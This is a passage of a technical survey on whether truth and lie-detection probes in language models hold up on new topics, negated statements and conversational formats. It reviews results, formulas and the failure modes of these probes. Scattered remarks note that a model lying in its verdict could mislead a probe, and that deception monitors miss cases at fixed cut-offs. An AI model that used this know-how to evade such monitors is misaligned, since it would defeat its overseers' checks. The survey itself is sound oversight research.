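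The other kind, expectation-inverted lying, is the dishonest-persona data, in which the statements are prefilled and a true one counts as a lie.

The probes' success on ordinary truths did not predict their near-chance scores on both kinds of lying. Comparing them with two imaginary probes shows why. One detects literal truth perfectly, and the other detects whether a reply is what the user expects. The table shows the AUROC for ranking honest replies above lies. The figures for the sycophantic set cover only cases where the model's first answer was correct, a restriction that barely changed the real probes' results.

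| Probe | Five kinds of truth | Sycophantic lies | Expectation-inverted lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Literal truth | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| User's expectation | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Real probes trained on one kind of truth | High | About 0.55 | About 0.55 |

On all five kinds of truth, the true reply is also the expected one, so both imaginary probes get a perfect score. Their scores differ only when the user expects something false. The real probes don't match either of them across the whole table, so they may track a mixture of signals or something else entirely. Reversed labels alone don't explain the low score of 0.55 on expectation-inverted lies, because a probe that still tracked literal truth there would score 0.

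Besides adding user pressure, the sycophantic set had harder questions, and the model wrote the replies, which named a letter instead of stating a fact. A comparison of base models with their chat versions suggests that the further training as assistants is also involved. Using a different regularisation setting, Ying and colleagues trained probes on the four sets of claims and tested them on sycophantic lies. The AUROC was 0.74 in the base versions of both the 70B and 8B Llama models, compared with 0.62 and 0.59 respectively in the chat versions.

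### Whether one direction covers every domain

Ying and colleagues based their case for a general truth direction on a probe trained on all the domains. Its accuracy ranged from 85% on logical claims to 100% on a simulated insider-trading scenario. To look for more such directions, they removed the probe's direction from the activations and trained again. After removing a series of shared directions, they could still train probes that worked on one domain but were close to chance on the others.

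However, a joint probe can succeed without finding anything common to all domains. Azizian and colleagues also trained one probe on all seven of their question sets, and it did only slightly worse than seven specialised probes. Adding up the specialised probes' weights worked about as well. If the specialised probes' directions are nearly at right angles, their sum can contain a usable part for each task without a shared signal. Ying and colleagues themselves raise a similar possibility, after finding that shifting Llama-3.1-8B's activations along most domain-specific directions made it favour correct answers more, while shifting them along the general direction made it favour them less.

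Either account could be right, so the joint result is no substitute for a test that leaves a domain out.

### Comparing probe directions

Ordinary cosine similarity is a poor guide to transfer. Ying and colleagues found values near zero for most pairs of domains, including the definitional and empirical pair with a transfer score of 0.99. They proposed a version that takes account of how the activations vary, called Mahalanobis cosine similarity:

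cos_Σ(w_A, w_B) = (w_Aᵀ Σ w_B) / [√(w_Aᵀ Σ w_A) × √(w_Bᵀ Σ w_B)]

w_A is the direction of the transferred probe, w_B is the direction of a probe trained in the test domain, and Σ is the covariance matrix of the test activations, which describes how much each number in the activations varies and how the numbers vary together. The ᵀ turns a column of numbers into a row so the multiplication gives a single value. If Σ is the identity matrix, the formula reduces to ordinary cosine similarity.

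For example, the probes w_A = (1, 3) and w_B = (1, −3) have an ordinary cosine similarity of (1 − 9)/10 = −0.8, so they seem almost opposed. But if the first number in the activation vector has a variance of 100 in the test data, the second has a variance of 1, and the two are uncorrelated, the Mahalanobis cosine similarity is (100 − 9)/(100 + 9) = 0.83. The probes differ only in the sign of their weight on the second number, which barely changes, so they rank most items in a similar order. Real activations are similarly uneven. The 70B model's vectors have 8,192 numbers, but most of the variation in these data lay along fewer than 200 directions.

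Across pairs of datasets, the Mahalanobis version of cosine similarity explained 98% of the variance in transfer AUROC, compared with 56% for the ordinary version. This is less surprising given that the formula is the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data, which is their covariance divided by the product of their standard deviations. The probe trained in the test domain is nearly perfect there, so any probe whose scores correlate strongly with that probe's scores will also rank true items above false ones.

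The measure can't predict performance on a domain without labels, because the tester needs labels to train w_B and could use them to score the transferred probe directly. It is more useful for interpreting other results, such as the low cosine similarities in *Correctness Is a Direction* and in Azizian and colleagues' work. Those similarities alone don't show that probes will fail to transfer, though Azizian and colleagues also measured the failures directly.

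### The same subject with more steps

Poulis and colleagues kept the subject fixed and varied how much work each statement requires. They built six tasks about cities and three about arithmetic, with balanced true and false statements about well-known places and whole numbers. Wrong answers to arithmetic problems differ from the right ones by at most 10, so they are not obviously wrong.

| Task | What the model has to do | Example |
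|---|---|---|
| F0 | Recall one fact | "The city of Paris is in France." |
| F1 | Recall one fact and apply "not" | "The city of Paris is not in Australia." |
| F2 | Check two facts joined by "and" | Paris is in France and Dortmund is in Germany |
| F3 | Count among two cities | "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in France: Paris, Marseille." |
| F4 | Count among five cities | Exactly 2 of five listed cities are in Germany |
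| F5 | Keep two counts over six cities | Exactly 2 of six listed cities are in Germany and 1 is in Greece |
| A1 | One operation | 37 + 15 = 52 |
| A2 | Two operations | (37 + 15) − 4 = 48 |
| A3 | Three operations | (37 + 15)/(12 − 8) = 13 |

The labels describe these input statements, not the model's output. At layer 25 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a probe trained on one-step arithmetic had an average AUROC of 0.96 on the three simplest city tasks. The subject had changed completely, but each judgement was still short. By contrast, another probe fell to 0.57 when the list grew from two cities to five, although the subject and most of the wording stayed the same. Similarly, an arithmetic probe trained on two operations scored below 0.65 on three.

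Poulis and colleagues trained and tested new probes on lists of three, four and five cities to find where the difficulty begins. The AUROC was close to 1 with two cities, dropped to about 0.8 with three, and changed little with longer lists. For two cities, the model can check whether both are in the named country, much as it would for two facts joined by "and". With three it apparently has to count, so the number of operations seems to matter more than the length of the list.

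Harder statements in these tasks are still longer, so length may explain part of the drop. The study also did not measure whether the models could answer the questions. When a probe fails on a five-city list, the model may not have computed the count, or it may represent the result in a way that a linear probe can't read. The pattern held in all four models, which ranged from 2 to 9 billion parameters. Probes on stronger models may work for statements that require more steps.

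Ying and colleagues changed the kind of truth but kept the difficulty similar, while Haller and colleagues changed only the surface form of the statements and kept the facts. The number of steps needed to judge a statement is the easiest change in subject matter to overlook, because a dataset can keep the same label, such as "geography", while the judgements become much harder. Negation also adds a step, but its effect depends strongly on the layer.

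### When a topic test is worth running

A topic test is most useful when the probe will be used on specialist subjects, or on judgements harder than those in its training data. A probe trained on general knowledge may fail on biology or mathematics, and one trained on single facts may fail on statements that combine several. If a developer wants to check medical advice, for example, the test set should contain medical questions that take as many reasoning steps as the real ones. Training on cities and testing on chemical elements would be a weak substitute, because probes often transfer between simple facts.

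The tester should also train a ceiling probe on the held-out questions and measure how often the model answers them correctly, because a frozen probe's low score means little if the model can't answer questions on the subject correctly.

A test on a held-out subject can be far too easy if all subjects share the same prompt templates. Nyoma (2026), in *Rift*, trained probes to detect lies about geography, science or history in Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, using 12 facts from each subject. Every probe had an AUROC of 1.000 on the other two subjects. But every lie followed an invitation to play a fiction game, while every honest answer followed a short, direct question. As Nyoma acknowledges, a probe that detected only the game prompt would also score 1.000 on any subject. The AUROC was at least 0.965 at every layer, which is also consistent with a surface cue in the prompt.

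The simplest remedy is to use the same prompts for honest and dishonest answers, or to hold out the prompt template along with the subject. For bare statements, running a wording-only classifier like Garg's on the same split as the probe can show whether the test is too easy, and it takes almost no extra effort.

A tester who plans to use a fixed cut-off should report errors for each held-out subject separately. In a test on unseen tasks, Azizian and colleagues found that ordinary probes classified an average of 34% of wrong answers as correct, but the 80th percentile across repeated runs and tasks was 69%. When they set the cut-off with a stricter method designed for several tasks at once, the average fell to 9%, but the share of correct answers classified as correct also fell, from 52% to 24%.

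## Hold out affirmative or negated wording

To hold out polarity, a tester trains a probe only on affirmative statements and scores it on negated ones, or the reverse. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) made this a standard check with an experiment in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*. They rebuilt Azaria and Mitchell's nonlinear probes on LLaMA 30b, an early Meta model, using its activations at the last word of each statement in three late layers. They then negated some of the statements about science and companies. For example, "The earth orbits the sun", labeled true, became "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", labeled false.

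The table gives the range of accuracies across the three layers. About half of the negated statements were true, so guessing would give roughly 50%.

| Test statements | Probe trained on affirmative statements only | Probe trained on some negated statements too |
|---|---|---|
| Science, affirmative | 81–83% | |
| Science, negated | 37–41% | 53–60% |
| Companies, affirmative | 72–77% | |
| Companies, negated | 43–56% | 57–63% |

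In the middle column, the training data also left out the topic of the test statements. But the probes still worked on a new topic when the statements were affirmative, so negation caused most of the drop.

A probe that completely ignored "not" would be right about a negated science statement only when it was wrong about the affirmative version, which is about 18% of the time. The actual accuracies lie between 18% and chance, which suggests that these probes learned a mixture of signals.

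For the last column, Levinstein and Herrmann trained probes on every affirmative dataset, plus negated statements about the other subject. Accuracy was still poor, and they concluded that the probes had probably learned a feature that only correlates with truth. However, the probes tested on negated science statements were trained on about 16,000 affirmative statements and only 550 negated ones, which may have been too few to change what the probes learned.

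### Why an affirmative probe inverts

Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, explain the failure with two directions in the activations, one that ignores polarity and one that depends on it. Their formula for a statement's activation h is

h = μ + τ·t_G + τ·p·t_P

Here μ is the average activation in the dataset, τ is +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and p is +1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. The vector t_G is the general truth direction, and t_P is the polarity-sensitive one. The product τ·p is +1 exactly when the statement would be true with "not" deleted, so t_P encodes the rival label "truth without 'not'". *Truth is Universal* reports this two-dimensional pattern in Gemma-7B, LLaMA-2-13B and LLaMA-3-8B.

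Substituting the two values of p gives

affirmative statements: h = μ + τ(t_G + t_P)

negated statements: h = μ + τ(t_G − t_P)

A difference-of-means probe trained on affirmative statements therefore points along t_G + t_P. Measured from the average, its score for a negated statement is

τ(t_G + t_P)·(t_G − t_P) = τ(|t_G|² − |t_P|²)

where |t_G| and |t_P| are the lengths of the vectors. The cross terms cancel, so this holds whatever the angle between them. If t_G is longer, the probe still ranks true negated statements above false ones. If t_P is longer, the ranking inverts, and if the lengths are equal, the probe can't separate the two groups at all.

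Suppose that t_G = (1, 0) and t_P = (0, 2), with lengths of 1 and 2.

| Statement | Truth | h − μ | Score of affirmative probe, w = (1, 2) | Score of general probe, w = (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Paris is in France" | True | (1, 2) | 5 | 1 |
| "Paris is in Australia" | False | (−1, −2) | −5 | −1 |
| "Paris is not in Australia" | True | (1, −2) | −3 | 1 |
| "Paris is not in France" | False | (−1, 2) | 3 | −1 |

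The affirmative probe has an AUROC of 1 on affirmative statements and 0 on negated ones. Pooling all four statements gives an AUROC of 0.75, which hides the inversion, so each polarity needs its own score.

Vicidomini (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction*, measured something close to this example in Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open-weight model. Each fact appeared in all four forms. A direction fitted to affirmative statements had an AUROC of 0.981 on new affirmative statements but 0.079 on negated ones. Memorised pairs such as Paris and France can't explain this inversion, because the test facts were absent from the training data. On the negated statements, t_G reached 0.954.

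The cosine similarity between the affirmative and negated truth directions was −0.415, compared with −0.6 in the example above. If the two directions are equally long, a cosine of −0.415 means t_P is about 1.6 times as long as t_G.

### Training on both polarities

The formula also shows how to avoid the inversion. If the training data contain equal numbers of true and false statements in each polarity, the average true activation is

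μ + ½(t_G + t_P) + ½(t_G − t_P) = μ + t_G

By the same calculation, the average false activation is μ − t_G. The difference of means is 2t_G, because t_P cancels. The tester doesn't need to give the probe labels for which statements are negated.

A few negated statements may not be enough. If a share a of the training statements is affirmative, the difference of means points along

t_G + (2a − 1)t_P

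With the vectors from the example and three affirmative statements for every negated one, this gives w = (1, 1). The probe scores "Paris is not in Australia" at −1 and "Paris is not in France" at +1, so it still rates the false negated statement above the true one. This inversion ends only when the affirmative share falls below 62.5%. In Levinstein and Herrmann's training data for the negated science test, the share was about 97%. The calculation is only a rough guide to their result because they used neural networks, which don't depend only on class averages and can learn more from a small group of examples.

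Marks and Tegmark found that adding negated statements about cities to the training data helped mainly on negated statements about Spanish translations, so what the probe learned from "not" in one subject carried over to another. Training with the added statements also produced directions with more influence on the model's judgements. In LLaMA-2-13B, Marks and Tegmark shifted the activations of false, affirmative translation statements along each probe's direction and measured how much this closed the gap between the model's responses to false and true statements. Adding the negated city statements raised the figure from 13% to 33% for logistic regression and from 77% to 85% for the difference of means.

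Other results in the same experiments fit the formula less well. Combining "larger than" with "smaller than" statements, which are also opposites, lowered the figure for the difference of means from 71% to 26%. In LLaMA-2-70B, the difference-of-means probe trained on both sets of city statements classified statements poorly, and Marks and Tegmark could not explain why. Balanced training is a sensible default, but the probe still needs testing on negated statements.

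Balanced data don't help a method that looks for the largest difference without using truth labels. Vicidomini paired true and false versions of statements, mixed the two polarities, and computed the main direction along which the versions differed. That direction had a cosine similarity of 0.959 with t_P and only 0.157 with t_G. The formula predicts this when t_P is longer than t_G, because the method doesn't use which member of each pair is true, so nothing cancels.

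### The result depends on the layer

The lengths of t_G and t_P change from layer to layer. The near-total inversion that Poulis and colleagues found at layers 4 to 10 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct disappears in the middle layers, where probes trained on affirmative city statements transfer well to negated ones.

The shares of truth-related variance along the two directions change in the same way. At layer 7, t_P accounted for about 0.38 and t_G for about 0.1, close to the four-to-one ratio of squared lengths in the worked example. At layer 12 each accounted for about 0.33, and by layer 16 t_G's share was larger than t_P's, which was falling. Bürger and colleagues had analysed layer 12, so Poulis and colleagues argue that the two-dimensional pattern is a stage in the model's processing rather than a fixed property of how it represents truth. The formula is also incomplete, since the two directions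 together account for only about half of the truth-related variance at layer 7 and two thirds at layer 12.

Marks and Tegmark had seen a similar progression in LLaMA-2-13B. At layer 6, the direction from false to true city statements was opposite for affirmative and negated wording. At layer 11 the two directions were roughly at right angles, as the formula predicts when t_G and t_P are equally long, and by layer 15 they were aligned. One of their interpretations is that early layers represent how closely two things are associated, such as Paris and France, and later layers represent something closer to truth.

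Whether a probe transfers to negated statements therefore depends on the layer as well as the probe. Affirmative test scores don't show which layers will fail, because in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct they were nearly perfect both where the probe inverted and where it transferred. Vicidomini chose layer 14 of 28 using only affirmative data, and the AUROC on negated statements at that layer was 0.079. Using a deeper layer doesn't guarantee transfer either, since Levinstein and Herrmann's probes failed near the end of LLaMA 30b.

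The safest approach is to score the probe on negated statements at every layer being considered. If the tester then picks the layer with the best score, the final score should come from new negated statements, preferably about other subjects.

### Which language models transfer

Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, argue that some language models don't represent truth consistently across negation, so they dispute the idea that Levinstein and Herrmann's probes were at fault. To test this, they trained four kinds of probe on affirmative statements about each of six topics, including cities, inventors and chemical symbols, then tested each probe on the negated versions of those statements.

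| Language model | Topics with successful transfer, out of 6 |
|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, base and chat | 0 |
| Llama-2-13B, base and chat | 4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, base and chat | 4 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, base | 5 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, chat | 6 |

More capable models did better, and from the chat version of Llama-2-13B onward, the kind of probe made little difference. But Bao and colleagues counted any AUROC above 0.5 as a success, so a probe at 0.51 would pass despite being useless for checking statements. If success on each topic were a coin toss, a model would pass on at least four of the six topics about 34% of the time. The results at the two ends of the table, no successes and six, are more informative because each would happen by chance less than 2% of the time.

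The choice of layer may also have limited transfer in some models. Bao and colleagues probed each model at the layer where true and false statements were most distinct relative to the variation within each group. For Llama-3.1-8B, this was layer 12 in the base version and layer 13 in the chat version, close to where Poulis and colleagues found the two directions evenly matched. The same probes might have transferred on more topics a few layers later.

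A larger model doesn't guarantee that a probe will transfer from affirmative to negated statements. In the published results that Garg compared with wording-only classifiers, a probe trained on affirmative statements about cities did better than chance on negated ones in LLaMA-2-13B but worse than chance in LLaMA-2-70B. The Llama-3.1 models that did well in Bao and colleagues' test differ from LLaMA-2 in both training data and size, so we can't tell from this comparison which one helped. Testers therefore have to repeat the polarity test for each new language model.

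### Separating truth from likelihood

Negation is also useful for checking whether a probe has learned how probable the text is. The correlations that Marks and Tegmark measured between truth and log probability change sign when the statements are negated, and they can be turned into a prediction for a probe that reads only likelihood. Suppose that the log probabilities of true and false statements follow bell curves with the same spread, and that there are equal numbers of each. For a correlation r, the gap between the two averages, in standard deviations, is

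d = 2r / √(1 − r²)

and the AUROC is Φ(d/√2), where Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a value.

| Statements | Correlation of truth with log probability | Predicted AUROC of a likelihood probe |
|---|---|---|
| Cities, affirmative | +0.85 | 0.99 |
| Cities, negated | −0.63 | 0.13 |
| Translations, affirmative | +0.95 | 1.00 |
| Translations, negated | −0.89 | Below 0.01 |

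A high score on either negated set would therefore almost rule out likelihood as the main signal.

A low score on negated statements is harder to interpret, because it could come from a probe that tracks likelihood or from one that tracks truth but ignores "not". To tell them apart, the tester needs true negated statements that are more probable as text than their false counterparts. People often write a negation to correct a mistake, so "Whales are not fish" is probably more likely text than "Whales are not mammals". A likelihood probe would rank this pair correctly, while a probe that ignores "not" would rank it backwards. The tester should check the log probabilities in the model under test instead of relying on intuition.

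### Negations the usual test leaves out

Most of these datasets negate a statement by adding a single "not". A probe could pass by classifying the statement as if "not" were absent, then flipping the result if the word appears. This shortcut works for every affirmative statement and every statement negated with a single "not", but it fails on other ways of denying something.

| Wording | True example | Why the shortcut can fail |
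|---|---|---|
| Double negation | "It is not the case that Paris is not in France" | It reverses the verdict once when it should do so twice |
| Implicit denial | "Paris lies outside Australia" | There is no "not" to trigger the reversal |
| "No" as an answer | "Is Paris in Australia?" answered with "No" | The denial is in the answer and the claim is in the question |

The formula doesn't settle these cases either, because p has only two values. *Truth is Universal* leaves it to future work to estimate whether a language model treats a statement as affirmative, negated or neither.

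Balancing affirmative and negated statements in training cancels only the part of the signal that reverses with polarity. In an online discussion of *Truth is Universal*, a reader asked whether t_G might be a mixture that includes a feature whose sign changes in French. One author replied that they could not rule this out, although t_G had transferred to new topics and types of statement. If all the training statements are in English, such a feature has the same sign throughout, so adding negated English statements would not remove it from the probe.

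Double negations and implicit denials are easy to add to a set of bare statements. Testing "no" answers takes more care, because the probe may read the word "No" instead of a full stop, and the claim is in someone else's question. The test should include both true and false "yes" answers and both true and false "no" answers, so that the probe can't succeed by recognising the answer word. A failure could still come from the question-and-answer format rather than the negation. Comparing "no" answers with "yes" answers in the same format helps to separate the two.

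## Hold out the format, from bare statement to conversation

To hold out the format, a tester trains a probe on claims presented one way and scores it on claims presented another way. Most truth probes are trained on bare statements, but their users usually want to check a chat assistant's replies. Going from statements to replies changes several things at once, which a tester can vary separately.

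| Part of the format | Training example | Test example |
|---|---|---|
| Kind of text | "Paris is in France." | "Which country is Paris in?" answered with "France" |
| Chat template | Plain text | The same text inside the markers that separate user and assistant turns |
| Length | One sentence | The same sentence after ten earlier exchanges |
| Position of the claim | The claim ends the text | Small talk follows the claim |
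| Token read | The full stop | The answer word, or the colon after "Answer" |
| Instruction | None | "Is the following correct?" before the statement |
| Surface style | "Paris is in France." | "Pariss is in Frnace." |

### A lie followed by small talk

The position of the claim can matter more than the switch to conversation. In *Exploring the generalization of LLM truth directions on conversational formats*, Ichmoukhamedov and Martens (2025) put 5,202 affirmative and negated statements on six topics into three short conversation formats, each ending with the assistant making the true or false claim. They also made a longer version of each conversation, with small talk after the claim. All the replies were prefilled, so a "lie" here is a false statement.

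They ran the conversations through Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Ministral-8B-Instruct and trained linear probes on the last token's activation. They held out the topic as well as the format. For example, they tested a probe on claims about cities in one format after training it on another format with the city claims removed.

Probes trained on bare statements transferred well to the short conversations but very poorly to the longer ones. Training on a short conversation format instead didn't improve transfer to the longer ones. A probe that Bürger and colleagues designed to handle both polarities failed in a similar way.

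Ichmoukhamedov and Martens suspected that the small talk drew the last token's attention away from the claim, so they ended every conversation, in training and testing, with a fixed phrase asking the model to judge whether the conversation contained a lie. Transfer from short to longer conversations improved greatly in all three formats, but transfer among the short ones got slightly worse. A control phrase about counting letters also helped, but less, so part of the gain came from ending every input in the same way and the rest from directing the model towards truth.

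The model may still encode whether the claim is true despite these failures. Later text can't change earlier activations, so a probe applied at the end of the claim would give the same score with or without the small talk. By the end of the small talk, the model is predicting the next word of a different exchange, and that word may depend little on whether the earlier claim was true.

In a test set, the tester knows where each claim ends, but a real reply may contain ten claims, none of them at the end. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025) argue in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* that this is why a probe can't assume a fixed position. Their method takes in every token in a statement and learns which ones are informative.

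A closing phrase avoids this search, but it produces one score for the whole conversation and doesn't identify which claim is false. Chat templates cause a similar but smaller problem because they add different numbers of tokens after a reply. *The Truth Was Never Gone* recommends using the template's structure to locate the token instead of counting back a fixed number of places.

### From statements to question answering

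In short question-and-answer formats, the claim usually stays at the end. Bao and colleagues trained probes on single-fact statements, then applied them to Llama-3.1-8B as it processed questions with answers. They took 50 questions from each of the 57 subjects in MMLU, a multiple-choice exam benchmark, and paired each question with the correct option and an incorrect one. For TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, they sampled 20 answers per question from the model.

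The probes transferred to both datasets and usually ranked answers better when the prompt included worked examples. On MMLU, making three of the five examples wrong had almost no effect, so the probes' scores seem to have depended on the final answer rather than the examples before it. The probes also transferred to questions about a supplied passage and to news summaries.

Probes trained on MMLU generally had lower AUROCs on new MMLU questions than the probes trained on statements, so their scores underestimate the ceiling. Simple statements may give a cleaner training signal than hard exam questions.

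Bao and colleagues then used a probe to filter the model's TriviaQA answers, keeping those with a predicted probability of truth above 0.5. Accuracy rose from 55.29% to 64.06%, and the filter kept 80.26% of the answers. The probe had transferred to a new format and to the model's own answers, but these figures imply that the filter kept about 65% of the wrong answers, along with about 93% of the correct ones.

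### Adding an instruction

Adding an instruction can change a probe even when the statements stay the same. Poulis and colleagues compared probes trained on bare statements with probes trained on the same statements placed between "Is the following correct?" and "Answer:". For simple facts about cities, the directions of the two probes were almost at right angles. Probes trained with differently worded questions about truth had directions close to one another.

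When Poulis and colleagues tested the bare-statement probes on the version with the question, the AUROC for simple affirmative and negated facts dropped sharply at certain layers. The drop was large across layers for the counting tasks and smaller for arithmetic.

Their controls suggest that "Answer:" causes much of the change. With the question but no "Answer:", the direction stayed close to the one for bare statements. With "Answer:" and an irrelevant opening, "Green table running bright", the direction moved further from it, though not as far as with a question about correctness. At "Answer:", the model is about to give a verdict, while at the end of a bare statement it could continue in many ways.

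Adding a question about truth also helped some probes generalize. A probe trained on two-step arithmetic transferred weakly to the simplest city tasks when both used bare statements, but its average AUROC was 0.96 when both included the question. The control openings didn't produce this improvement. The benefit also depended on the model. In the two Gemma models, it appeared mainly for probes trained on counting tasks.

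A tester could therefore add a question about truth to every input, much like Ichmoukhamedov and Martens' closing phrase. The risk is that the probe learns to predict the verdict the model is about to give. That verdict normally matches what the model represents as true, but a model that would lie in its verdict could mislead the probe.

Different wordings of an instruction won't always give results as similar as those Poulis and colleagues found. Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, studied directions meant to show whether a model recognises that it is being tested. Two directions built with the same prompt wording but different items had a cosine similarity of 0.9995, compared with 0.37 for directions built with different wordings. For deception probes, *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) attributes 70.6% of the variation in performance to the choice of system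 prompt and only 2.5% to the training data. These probes have other targets, but the results are a good reason to test a truth probe with more than one prompt.

### Conversations that change the model's answers

A conversation can invert a probe's results as well as separate the claim from the token being read. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained probes on yes-or-no questions in Gemma 3 27B, reading the "Yes" or "No" token in the answer. A probe trained without any earlier conversation gave inverted results when the user declared "opposite day" and asked for reversed answers. The researchers therefore included opposite-day examples in the training data for their main experiments.

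They then replayed longer conversations, including one in which the assistant describes the spiritual power of chakras and eventually calls itself a god. The probe still separated right from wrong answers to basic science questions, but it reversed the two on questions about the conversation's subject. Gemma's accuracy on the chakra questions also fell, from 77.8% to 0%, while its accuracy on general facts was still 95%.

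The inversion also occurred in a conversation about machine consciousness, both when the researchers replayed an existing script and when Gemma wrote its own side. The labels there are more debatable, since they include an answer to whether the model has subjective experience. Science-fiction stories had a much weaker effect than the conversations, so text length alone doesn't explain the inversion.

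A test that puts unrelated chat before a fact about Paris would miss this failure, so the test claims need to be about the conversation's topic, especially if the user or assistant has been arguing for something false.

### Typos, odd punctuation and word order

Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, tested how much changes in surface style make truth harder for probes to detect. They altered statements and question–answer pairs from four datasets, then trained and tested new probes on each altered version. Their scores therefore estimate the best a probe can do in each style, not how well an existing probe would transfer without retraining.

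They used perplexity to measure how unfamiliar the altered text was to the model:

perplexity = exp[−(1/N) × Σ log P(token i given the earlier tokens)]

N is the number of tokens. Perplexity is higher for less expected text. If the model gives every token a probability of one tenth, the perplexity is 10. To check this measure, they used OLMo, a model with public training data. Statements with higher perplexity tended to contain word sequences that were rarer in that data. The correlation between perplexity and a measure of how common the sequences were was −0.69.

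The table shows a small nonlinear probe's results for Azaria and Mitchell's simple statements in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. A linear probe behaved similarly.

| Alteration | How they made it | Perplexity | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typos | One to five random character edits | Rose | Fell in line with perplexity |
| Stray punctuation | A mark every 25, 20, 15, 10 or 5 characters | Rose | Fell in line with perplexity |
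| Unusual word order | "Much to learn, you still have" | Rose | Fell in line with perplexity |
| Translation | Machine translation into French or Spanish | Barely changed | Fell more than perplexity would suggest |
| Negation | Automatic insertion of "not" | Barely changed | Barely changed |

The result for negation doesn't conflict with the inversions of affirmative-only probes, because these probes trained on negated statements.

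Haller and colleagues summarised the losses by fitting a line relating AUROC to perplexity, where a steeper negative slope means a faster loss. For linear probes on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the slope was −0.46 on the simple statements and −1.89 on MMLU. For the 70-billion-parameter version, the slopes were −0.98 and −3.35. The paper calls these slopes standardised, but a slope between two fully standardised variables can't go below −1, so the values are safer to use for ranking than as effect sizes.

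The decline seemed especially steep for long questions. In the 8B model, the slope was −2.04 for world history and −0.57 for sociology, although the starting AUROCs were similar (0.83 and 0.80). The history questions were about ten times as long. Restricting MMLU to questions the model had answered correctly in their original form didn't make the slope shallower, so ignorance of the facts doesn't explain the decline.

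The results for the 70B model give some reason to doubt Haller and colleagues' conclusion that the models' knowledge is itself brittle. When asked directly whether each statement was correct, the 70B model gave judgements that held up better than the 8B model's, even though its probes did worse. The researchers also probed only six layers in each model. In the 70B model, which has 80 layers, they skipped every layer between layer 28 and the eighth from last, including the region that Ying and colleagues found best for transfer. The probes may therefore have missed information that the model could still use.

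### Ranking failure and threshold shift

A probe can fail in a new format because it no longer ranks true claims above false ones, or because its scores have moved relative to a fixed cut-off. Suppose the new format adds the same vector d to every activation. Each score becomes

w·(h + d) + b = (w·h + b) + w·d

Every score changes by w·d, so the AUROC stays the same but a fixed alarm level misfires.

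For example, suppose that in the training format true statements score 2 on average and false ones −1, and that each group's scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The tester flags any statement that scores below 0.355, a threshold chosen to flag 5% of true statements.

| Condition | Average score, true | Average score, false | AUROC | True statements flagged | False statements flagged |
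|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training format | 2 | −1 | 0.98 | 5% | 91% |
| All scores fall by 1.5 | 0.5 | −2.5 | 0.98 | 44% | 99.8% |
| All scores rise by 1.5 | 3.5 | 0.5 | 0.98 | 0.1% | 44% |
| Ranking lost | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 44% | 44% |

If all the scores fall, the alarm flags 44% of true statements, the same share as when the ranking is lost. Lowering the cut-off by 1.5 corrects the shift completely, but no cut-off can restore a lost ranking. The tester needs labelled examples from the new format to tell the two cases apart.

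Both kinds of failure occur when a probe trained on plain text is used on text in a chat template. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) found that only the offset moved at their chosen layers, where AUROC was at least 0.92, but ranking fell to chance at layers 24 to 30 of a 70B Llama model. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* introduces a chat-adapted version of a statement-trained probe because the original can perform poorly in chat.

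Ichmoukhamedov and Martens subtracted the average activation for each format and topic, which removed any overall shift between them. A shifted threshold alone therefore does not explain the poor transfer to longer conversations. But a user checking one new conversation has no such average to subtract, so even the probes that transferred well may not work with a fixed threshold.

Subtracting an average also assumes that the mix of true and false claims stays similar. In the example above, a cut-off at the average score works well when half of the statements are true. If 90% are true, the average rises to 1.7, and a cut-off there labels 38% of the true statements false. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* instead subtracts the median score on a separate set of ordinary instructions. This median doesn't depend on the mix of true and false claims, but the instructions need to resemble the new format.

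Several other results show why a tester should report errors at the actual cut-off. Bao and colleagues found that adding worked examples to the prompt sometimes improved a probe's ranking but made its probabilities less accurate. In *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026), a monitor for AI agents had an AUROC of 0.957 but caught only 64% of the target cases at a cut-off chosen to keep false alarms to 5%. On a second dataset, the AUROC was 0.935 and the detection rate was 72%. The main problem there was that the scores of target and non-target cases overlapped too much at the extremes, so moving the cut-off to catch more target cases would also cause more false alarms.

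The method for setting the cut-off matters too. *Did you lie?* reproduced an earlier deception probe's published performance only by setting the cut-off from individual token scores pooled across all responses. The earlier paper had described averaging the scores within each response first, but that didn't give the published result. *Beyond AUROC* (2026) adds that a cut-off set on curated prompts may produce a different false-alarm rate on real users' messages, which a test using only curated conversations can't reveal.

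### Which format changes to test

A probe that monitors a chat assistant will encounter the chat template, a system prompt, earlier turns and claims in the middle of a reply. Developers should test these before heavy typos or unusual word order, which are rare in an assistant's own text. Users do make typos, so the surrounding conversation should include mild ones. Adding stray punctuation every five characters is useful for studying how models represent truth, but developers can learn little from it about ordinary use.

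A test that moves only from statements to questions leaves out most of these changes. The answer is short and comes last, where the probe reads it, so a probe could pass this test and still fail when the assistant adds a friendly closing sentence. The user also wants the correct answer, so a probe could pass by tracking the prescribed answer rather than truth.

A better test places matched true and false claims in the middle of realistic replies, using the intended system prompt, token position and cut-off. If the aim is to detect a change in what a model believes, the tester should also run the same conversations through an unmodified model as a baseline. In *Believe It or Not* (2025), probes trained on statements gave high truth scores to false claims in multiple-choice and chat formats, even in a model that had not been trained on those falsehoods. Without that baseline, a tester could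 have mistaken the probes' poor transfer to new formats for a successfully implanted belief.

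## Hold out the language

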